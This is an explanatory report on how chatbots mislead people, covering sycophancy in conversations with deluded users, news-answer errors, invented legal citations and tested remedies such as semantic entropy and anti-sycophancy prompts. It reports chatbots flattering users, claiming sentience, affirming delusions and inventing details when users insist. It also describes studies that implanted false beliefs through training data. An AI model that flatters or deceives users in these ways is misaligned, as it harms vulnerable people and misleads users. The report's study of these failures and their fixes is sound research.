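The paper gives two figures for the share of the chatbots' messages that were sycophantic, more than 70% in one place and more than 80% in another. Both overstate how many replies were misleading, because they include summaries of what the user had just said, which a good listener might also offer. More worryingly, 37.5% of the chatbots' messages ascribed grand significance to the user or the conversation. One chatbot told a user that his idea was the kind that becomes intellectual property worth billions.

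Moore and colleagues had no logs from people who weren't harmed, so they can't say whether the sycophancy caused the delusions. In the ELEPHANT audit, models comforted users without criticism in most replies to ordinary requests for advice, which suggests heavy sycophancy is common in conversations that end well. In the logs, conversations also tended to continue longer after the chatbot claimed to be sentient. That claim may have kept people talking, or chatbots may be more likely to make it to people who are already absorbed.

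About four-fifths of the conversations were with GPT-4o, now an old model. *DelusionEval* (2026) tests newer models on 677 conversation histories from 18 users who reported delusional spirals, and compares their replies with the original chatbot's. The newer models still showed the behaviours that Moore's team had catalogued. The New York Times had found similar results in its smaller test with Brooks's transcript.

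### Answers about the news

Transcripts alone seldom show whether an answer was correct, but news organisations can check answers about their own reporting. In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, published a study of this kind with the BBC, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about current affairs in 14 languages.

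EBU (2025) found at least one significant problem in 45% of the AI assistants' answers about news. Sources were missing, misleading or wrong in 31%, and 20% had major accuracy errors, including invented details and outdated information. The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds* adds that 81% had some kind of problem.

The 20% figure is the best guide to how often these answers would mislead someone about the news. Another 25% of answers had a significant problem but no major error of accuracy. Many of these probably had bad sourcing, which may or may not mislead people. An answer with no source leaves readers unable to check it, while one that credits the BBC with a claim it never made gives them a false belief about the BBC.

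Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of its sourcing. The other three assistants averaged about 35%, assuming the journalists assessed equal numbers of answers from each assistant. EBU and BBC report that, in the BBC's part of the work, the share of answers with significant problems fell to 37%, from 51% in a similar BBC study earlier in 2025.

The study tested real products, but the broadcasters asked the questions, so the figures may not reflect how the assistants answer what users ask. It also measured the quality of the answers without testing whether readers believed them. Public broadcasters compete with chatbots for attention, which gives them a reason to judge the answers strictly. *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a page from the German broadcaster DW, reports that the EBU was seeking ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. That would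 be useful because all four assistants have changed since the study, and the 2025 figures may no longer describe them.

### Invented cases in court

Someone who files an invented court decision probably believed it was real, or at least didn't check. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, has collected examples from around the world since 2025. He includes a case when a court or tribunal finds or implies that someone relied on material that an AI system made up, usually a fake citation but sometimes another kind of argument or evidence. At his discretion, he also includes some decisions in which a person's use of AI was alleged but never confirmed.

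The list has grown quickly. Willison (2025), in *AI Hallucination Cases*, reported 116 cases on 25 May 2025, and MPR News (2025) reported 206 on 10 July. Charlotin's page listed 1,455 on 17 May 2026. Vaquill AI, a legal technology company, reported 2,184 by 10 October, including 1,492 in the United States. The list grew by an average of about two cases a day in mid-2025, four a day over the next ten months, and five a day after that.

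Some of those additions may be older decisions that Charlotin had only just found. But Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* reports 574 American cases from the first half of 2026, compared with 526 from the whole of 2025. More people may have been using chatbots for legal work, and judges and opposing lawyers had learned to look for fakes, so the increase doesn't mean that chatbots were inventing more.

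Lawyers' growing use of AI probably explains only part of the increase. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms) said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier, a share already too high to double. But most of the people in Charlotin's database had no lawyer, and their use of AI may have grown much faster.

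The count leaves out many errors. A fake that nobody notices won't enter the database, and one that opposing counsel notices may not either, if it is withdrawn before the judge writes about it. Charlotin told NPR he suspected there were many more. The total also depends on the rules for counting. The British list in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached 100 in October 2026 by including suspected cases as well as confirmed ones.

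The company LawDistrict sorted 3,609 of the documented errors by type. According to Legal Reader, 53% were citations of cases that don't exist, 26% were misdescriptions of real cases, and 20% were false quotations. Misdescriptions may be more common than this suggests, because they are harder to catch than invented cases. Nobody has counted how many filings people prepare with AI, so the database can't show what share contain inventions.

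### Use, trust and checking

Surveys can show how many people are exposed to these errors. The Reuters Institute's annual report on news habits (2026) is based on a YouGov survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. In the institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 10% of respondents said they used chatbots for news every week, up from 7% a year earlier, and only 1% called AI their main source of news. Use ranged from 17% in the youngest group to 5% in the oldest. Press Gazette notes that use did not rise in Britain or the United States.

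Among all respondents, 20% trusted news from chatbots. The share was 44% among chatbot users and 17% among non-users. A survey taken at one time can't show whether people who trust chatbots are more willing to use them or whether using them builds trust.

Perhaps half of the people who use chatbots for news say they regularly click through to the original sources. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* puts the figure at "only 4 percent", beside the 44% of users who trust chatbot news, so it is easy to misread as a share of users. The 4% is actually a share of everyone surveyed in the 27 markets where the institute asked this question, and only 9% of those people used chatbots for news. Dividing 4 by 9 gives about 44% of users, or between 37% and 53% allowing for rounding.

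Respondents may exaggerate, because people tend to describe their habits as better than they are. Users who click through from a chatbot also aren't necessarily checking its answer. Of these users, 51% said they wanted more detail, though they were more likely than people coming from search engines or social media to say they wanted to verify the news. A third of those who use chatbots for news ask them to judge how reliable a source is, but a chatbot that is wrong about the news may also be wrong about the source.

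These figures cover only news, and people who check a headline may not check a claim about a garden tool. Personal conversations may matter more. Moore and colleagues cite representative surveys that found 24% of American adults had used chatbots for mental health and 16% for companionship. In the Claude study, about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three harms, compared with less than 1% of conversations about software.

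### From a rate to a number of people

One conversation in 2,100 sounds like very few, but popular chatbots have an enormous number of conversations. Sharma and colleagues assume a chatbot with 100 million a day. That is probably cautious, since it comes to less than one a week for each of the 800 million people who were using ChatGPT weekly in late 2025. If users show signs of a false belief in 0.048% of conversations, the number of such conversations in a week is

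100 million × 7 × 0.00048 = 336,000

Some people will have several of them in a week. If each affected person has one, 336,000 people are affected, and if each has ten, 33,600 are. Multiplying by 52 would not give the number of people affected in a year, because many people would be counted in more than one week.

The calculation also assumes that the rate for Claude in December 2025 applies to other chatbots and that Claude Opus 4.5 counted correctly. About 40% of Claude conversations involve software, where the risk is low, so a chatbot that people use more for personal matters could have a higher rate. A newer model might have a lower one. If the true rate were a tenth as high, there would still be 33,600 such conversations a week.

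A developer could easily miss a problem this rare before release. At this rate, a trial of 1,000 conversations has a 62% chance of including none that show signs of a false belief.

### Why the records do not separate the three sources

If the conversation about the pruning saw had been among the 1.5 million that Anthropic studied, Claude Opus 4.5 could have detected that the chatbot accepted the man's story about his grandfather without evidence. It would probably have missed the error about the toolmaker, because it was trained on similar books, and nothing would have suggested that the patent number was wrong unless the model looked it up. The conversation would then have counted as sycophancy, although two of its three errors had other sources.

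Charlotin's database has the opposite bias, because his rules are designed to find invented material. If a textbook misstates a legal rule and a chatbot repeats it, the litigant may lose the argument, but the case won't enter the database. Court decisions are also unlikely to record how readily a chatbot supplied whatever the litigant asked for, as ChatGPT did for Steven Schwartz.

The broadcasters' category for accuracy errors combines invented details with outdated information. The outdated information could come from the model's training text or from an old page it found by searching, and the published percentages don't separate these.

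A company could learn more by sampling false answers from its own logs and asking the model each question again with the user's own claims removed. But someone would first have to check the facts to find the false answers, which takes far more work than having a model read transcripts.

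## Checks and remedies that have been tested

Asking a chatbot the same question several times can help reveal an invented answer. Researchers have turned this check into a measure called semantic entropy and tested which errors it misses.

### Ten answers to one question

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, had models answer each question ten times and used another model to group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer to a question about the capital of France. In the simplest version, p is the share of the answers in a group, and

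semantic entropy = −(p × ln p, added up over all the groups)

For a question about somebody's birthday, ten answers might give these results.

| Ten answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| Ten different dates | 2.30 |
| 4 May seven times, 5 May twice, 9 June once | 0.80 |
| The same date ten times | 0 |

If a model gives ten different dates when asked the same question ten times, this suggests it is inventing them, because a model that had learned the date would repeat it. A date it gives all ten times may well be correct. If that date is wrong, the model has probably learned a mistake or has a tendency to favour that answer.

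Semantic entropy was fairly good at picking out wrong answers across 30 combinations of models and question sets. Given one right and one wrong answer at random, it rated the wrong one as less certain 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A similar measure based on exact wording scored 69%, and asking the model whether its own answer was true scored 70%. The models tested are now old.

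Long answers are harder to check because a model may mention different facts each time. For GPT-4's biographies of 21 minor public figures, Farquhar and colleagues split the text into 150 claims, wrote questions that each claim would answer, and asked the model those questions. The man with the pruning saw could do the same by asking only for the patent number.

The grouping can raise false alarms. In one example, a model sometimes said that a television service began in 1998 and sometimes gave the date as 1 October 1998. The method counted these as different answers, although both were right. It also takes about ten times as much computation as answering once, plus the computation needed to compare the answers.

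### Wrong answers that repeat

Farquhar and colleagues say that their method, semantic entropy, does not help with mistakes a model has learned from its training data. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how well it detects errors that a model repeats. They compared a model's main answer with 15 more and counted an error as repeated if all 16 meant the same thing. On science questions, semantic entropy scored 88% on one Llama model's varying errors but 46% on its repeated ones, slightly worse than guessing. A repeated error has an entropy of zero, so by this measure it looks at least as trustworthy as any correct answer.

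Larger models made far fewer varying errors than smaller models, but about as many repeated ones. Tan and colleagues suspect that repeated errors come from misconceptions in the training data or from biases introduced later, but they did not test either explanation.

A model's habits can cause some of its confident errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that, on a hard multiple-choice science test, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong on 28% of the questions for everyone who ran it. Some of the agreement between answers came from the order of the options, since one model tended to avoid option D whatever it contained. Shuffling the options exposes this habit, but repeating the question with the options in the same order does not. Some answers in the test's answer key may also have been wrong.

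Asking a model the same question again to see whether its answer changes is a weaker check for errors when the model reasons step by step, because its wrong answers are more likely to match. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared two Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning raised the chance that two wrong answers matched in all ten comparisons. For the larger model on one set of competition mathematics problems, that chance rose from 10% to 19%. But reasoning also reduced the share of problems that the models usually got wrong, from 37% to 14% on average.

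### Changing the opinion, the language or the model

Other checks change something about the question. The table shows what one would expect for the three errors about the saw.

| Check | Patent number | Toolmaker | Agreement about the grandfather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask ten times | Changes | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| Reverse the user's opinion | Changes or disappears | Stays the same | Changes |
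| Ask in another language | Changes | May change | Stays the same |
| Ask another developer's model | Changes | Often stays the same | Often stays the same |

The man could start a new conversation, with the chatbot's memory turned off, and state the opposite opinion: "My neighbour credits his own grandfather with the saw, but I doubt it." If the chatbot now doubts it too, its first answer depended on what he wanted to hear. This check can't detect a slant that is the same for every user, such as a habit of recommending one company's saws.

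Reversing the opinion may also remove an invented detail, because agreement sometimes leads to invention. RIT's *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie* describes models that invented film scenes mentioning Hitler after a user insisted that such scenes existed. According to Munmun De Choudhury, a professor at Georgia Tech, models can internally recognise that a claim is false but still affirm and elaborate on it when a user persists. If reversing the opinion removes both the grandfather and the patent number from the answer, the chatbot still made up the number, but agreeing with the man prompted it to do so.

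Users may have to test their own chatbots because published audits don't always name the models. In *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist*, Illingworth (2026) notes that the UNESCO climate report gives no results by model for its experiment on pushback. He tried three false climate claims on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, with three kinds of pressure. Only ChatGPT gave way, after he claimed to be a scientist. He ran 27 conversations, one for each combination of chatbot, claim and pressure, so another attempt might turn out differently.

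Asking a question again in another language is most useful on subjects such as disputed borders, where speakers of different languages have written different things. But a difference between the two answers doesn't show which is right. It may also come from missing knowledge rather than a slant, because models are less accurate in languages with little training text. If the answers agree, both may still be wrong because of the same mistake in translation.

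Asking another developer's model is a good way to catch many of the errors that a model repeats. Tan and colleagues found that, of the questions to which Qwen2.5-14B gave the same wrong answer every time, a larger Llama model consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6%. They used this difference to build a detector that reads the internal numbers of a second model as well as those of the first. Adding the second model raised the detector's score on the Llama model's repeated errors in science from 79% to 87%.

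That 9.6% is an average over all kinds of question, and the overlap should be much greater where both developers trained on the same faulty text. The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", for example, survived in models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) also cites evidence that confident errors recur across providers. A second chatbot would probably name the same toolmaker, and the man might take that as confirmation. He needs a source that doesn't depend on the gardening books, such as a dated catalogue or the patent register.

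### Declining to answer and looking things up

A developer can use semantic entropy to decide when a chatbot should decline to answer. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, and the developer withholds the 20 least certain answers, of which 15 are wrong. Wrong answers fall from 40 to 25, and accuracy on the remaining questions rises from 60% to 69%, but users also lose five correct answers. Farquhar and colleagues found that withholding uncertain answers improved accuracy on the rest.

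A model can also learn during training to abstain, without having to sample ten answers. In *TruthRL* (2025), Wei and colleagues rewarded correct answers, gave nothing for abstaining and penalised false answers, much as Kalai and colleagues recommend for tests. Wei's team reported about 29% fewer hallucinations than with ordinary right-or-wrong rewards. The result supports the claim that right-or-wrong scoring encourages guessing, but the experiment used fairly small open models.

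A one-line warning in the prompt can make chatbots less likely to elaborate on false information. Researchers at Mount Sinai, a hospital group in New York, gave chatbots medical questions that contained a made-up detail. According to ScienceBlog's *AI Chatbots Often Spread Medical Falsehoods, Study Finds* (2025), the chatbots elaborated on the detail in 66% of cases on average. Adding a line warning that some of the information might be wrong reduced the average to 44%, and GPT-4o's rate from 53% to 23%. Lowering the temperature made no significant difference, probably because it makes a model's answers more repetitive without making them better informed.

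Web search halved Claude's share of unsupported claims in tests by Fan and colleagues. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* recommends that hospitals restrict a system to sources they have approved, partly because the system can then decline to answer when those sources contain no evidence. This limits what the system can answer, and an approved source may still be wrong or out of date.

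### Telling a model not to agree

A developer can change the system prompt in minutes. Clubic reports that Lorenzo de la Loza and Vijay Madisetti of Georgia Tech tested such a change in a study published in *ACM AI Letters* on 30 September 2026. Following the approach of Psychosis-Bench, they ran 1,280 simulated conversations with eight models, using 16 scenarios in which a user expresses delusions. Adding an instruction not to support the user's claims merely to be agreeable reduced the confirmation of delusions by 73.8%. The reduction rose to 77% when the prompt also told the model to reread each reply before sending it and check whether it was confirming a belief out of sycophancy.

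The percentages are relative. If a model had confirmed delusions in 50 of 100 replies, the instruction would leave about 13, and the rereading would leave between 11 and 12. The extra step therefore adds little and makes every reply slower and more expensive.

The researchers acknowledge that they tested only simulated conversations. A deluded person may argue for weeks, as Allan Brooks did. A good next test would use the real conversation histories in *DelusionEval* to see whether the instruction still works once a conversation has gone wrong.

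The instruction could also make a model too sceptical, as similar instructions sometimes did in the audit of Chinese models. Tests of such instructions should therefore include users who are right, such as a patient who correctly suspects that her doctor missed something.

Users can paste a similar instruction into the settings of ChatGPT or Claude. Clubic expects this to work less well because training has built the habit into the model, so it may return in a long conversation, especially if the user insists. This is plausible, but Clubic offers no measurements.

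### Training that blocks a habit

Some researchers try to keep a model from learning a bad habit, such as flattery, by encouraging the habit during training. The developer either adds the internal pattern for flattery to the model's activations or adds a prompt that asks for flattery. The model then doesn't have to change much to match the flattering examples in its training data, so it learns less of the habit. After training, the developer removes the pattern or the prompt.

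In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods on six traits, including sycophancy and hallucination. Their most detailed experiment used a small Qwen model and a trait they called "evil", which is easy to recognise. They trained the model on harmful replies written entirely in capital letters. An ideal defence would let the model learn to write in capitals without becoming malicious.

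| Defence during training | "Evil" score, 0 to 100 | Text in capitals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9 | 99.4% |
| Adding the internal pattern | 37.5 | 50.8% |
| Adding a prompt | 31.5 | 54.8% |

Both methods blocked much of the malice but also about half of the harmless lesson. Stronger settings blocked nearly all of the malice but also blocked the capitals. In a separate test on sycophancy, a single fixed prompt used throughout training reduced the average score from 94.1 to 5.6.

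If a model already has the habit, adding the pattern works much better than adding a prompt. When the researchers continued training a model that was already "evil", the pattern lowered its score by 61 points compared with undefended training, while the prompts lowered it by less than one point. This matters for sycophancy because it seems to exist to some extent before post-training.

These methods could help a company train a model on users' thumbs-up clicks without teaching it to flatter. But the company must know which habit to block, and the harmless traits the model loses, perhaps including warmth, may be harder to notice than capital letters.

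### Publishing the instructions

Publishing system prompts and behaviour documents makes some of a model's habits easier to trace, though it doesn't stop the model from misleading people. Because xAI had put Grok's prompts online, reporters could connect its behaviour in July 2025 with the line about politically incorrect claims. An auditor can also run a model with and without one sentence of a published prompt and compare the answers, which gives far better evidence than asking the chatbot why it said something.

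Publishing system prompts can't reveal habits that came from training, and businesses that build products on a model rarely publish theirs. The GPT-4o update also showed that a model may not follow a written rule.

Joshua Au Yeung, who led the work on Psychosis-Bench, told the medical journal publisher JMIR that it was no surprise that the best results came from Anthropic, which he called the only company publishing research on sycophancy. He credited its "constitutional AI", a method of training models on written principles. His opinion is informed, but the companies' models differ in many other ways.

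### Correcting what a model has learned

Errors in the learned world model are the hardest to fix because someone has to discover them first, and the usual checks can all miss them. Even a human grader who looks up the toolmaker in a gardening book will mark the wrong answer correct, because the book contains the same error.

A developer who knows about an error could try to change that one fact in the model. In 2022 Meng and colleagues altered a small part of an open model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Cohen and colleagues later found that such edits often don't carry over to related facts. A model edited to name the saw's true inventor might still give the toolmaker's nationality as the inventor's, or date the saw to the toolmaker's lifetime.

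Slocum and colleagues implanted a false baking temperature by adding text to the training data, and the error spread to related tasks. Adding text that states the true claim should likewise spread a correction more widely, but few errors are important enough to justify 40,000 documents each.

The wording of training documents may matter. AI Directory's *study ai models learn false claims even when labeled false* describes a preprint on "negation neglect". Researchers trained models on documents about six absurd claims, such as that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. Some models came to treat the claims as true even though the documents warned that they were false. If this also happens in ordinary pretraining, articles that debunk a myth could help teach it to models. Developers might do better with text that states the correct fact without mentioning the myth.

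Collecting a wider range of text could correct errors that nobody has noticed, such as weak climate science in Swahili, but only if the new text contains independent knowledge. Another thousand websites that copied the gardening books would make a model more likely to repeat the toolmaker's name, while a few archives of old trade catalogues might contradict it.

*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) proposes systems that record where information came from. For the saw, a useful record would show that 30 books all rely on one early author. The proposal, from researchers at Google, is untested, and the copying may have happened long before anyone kept such records.

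### When people dismiss the correction

A model that contradicts its users helps them only if they take some notice. Atakan Atamer, Olivia Pinto and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether people do, in a study of 482 American adults. Participants considered an imaginary dilemma, such as whether to forgive a partner who had cheated, made a choice and rated how strongly they believed in it. They then read an AI reply that either supported or challenged their reasoning. Gadget published the university's account of the study as *What happens when AI disagrees with you?*

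People became more confident when the AI supported them, but not significantly less confident when it challenged them. Those it challenged were more likely to describe it as machine-like and less able to understand emotions, and they were less interested in using it for similar conversations.

The experiment gives some limited reason not to rely on disagreement alone. The dilemmas had no right answer, so people who kept their opinion weren't making a mistake. They also read only one reply. And if agreement raises confidence while disagreement leaves it unchanged, a developer can still prevent harm by making a model agree less.

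Evidence may persuade people when argument doesn't. In Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle, people became less confident in their guess when the chatbot showed them examples that contradicted it. The man with the saw might ignore a chatbot that only expresses doubt about his grandfather, but he would find it hard to ignore an advertisement for the saw printed before his grandfather was born.

Lee argues that developers can fix sycophancy and that the harder question is whether people want them to. A company whose chatbot usefully disagrees with users may lose customers to competitors whose chatbots flatter, which is one reason to consider rules that apply to every company.

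### Rules on accuracy and neutrality

Several duties in the EU's AI Act bear on misleading answers. Companies must tell people when they are talking to an AI system, and developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data. These summaries could help researchers trace errors like the one about microscopy. The Act's accuracy requirements cover only high-risk uses, such as hiring, and a 2026 amendment postponed them until at least December 2027.

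The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, requires personal data to be accurate. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) cites the case of a Norwegian man who asked ChatGPT about himself and read the false claim that he had murdered his children. The law gives him grounds for a complaint, but it does not protect the dead, so it would not cover a false claim about someone's late grandfather.

Li and colleagues warn that making accuracy the main target can lead people to trust AI too much. Suppose a chatbot gets 10% of its answers wrong and users check 60% of all answers. Users then miss four errors in every 100 answers. If the error rate falls to 5% but users check only 10% of answers, they miss 4.5. Nobody has shown that checking falls this sharply, and Li and colleagues don't oppose better accuracy. But a law that requires accuracy could reduce the risk by also requiring systems to show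 how uncertain they are.

Business Standard reports that 42 US state attorneys general have warned AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs" and threatened legal action. Federal policy has focused on political bias. President Trump's July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires language models bought by federal agencies to be ideologically neutral and "truth-seeking", which includes acknowledging uncertainty. Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Companies can meet the order's disclosure requirement by supplying documents such as the system prompt.

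There is a reasonable case for such an order. A government is entitled to decide what it buys, and civil servants shouldn't have to work with a tool that someone has secretly slanted. The order cites an AI model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including Vikings, which matches Google's failure with Gemini. Without a public standard, each company defines neutrality for itself and grades its own models, whereas elected officials have to answer to voters.

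The main objection is that a government has a stake in how models describe it. Chinese rules show how far a government can go in controlling this, although an American purchasing rule is much weaker than censorship. The definition can also change with each election. The 2025 order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of ideological dogma and no example from the political right, so critics can argue that it is already partisan. Because companies often sell much the same model to everybody, a rule for federal agencies could also affect what the public reads.

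Requiring companies to disclose the instructions they give their AI systems is easier to defend than requiring neutral answers, because officials don't have to decide which answers are neutral. Disclosure would help expose a slant that a company had written into a system prompt, but it would do little about an unintended slant, such as the one Fulay and colleagues found in reward models they had trained only to prefer true statements.
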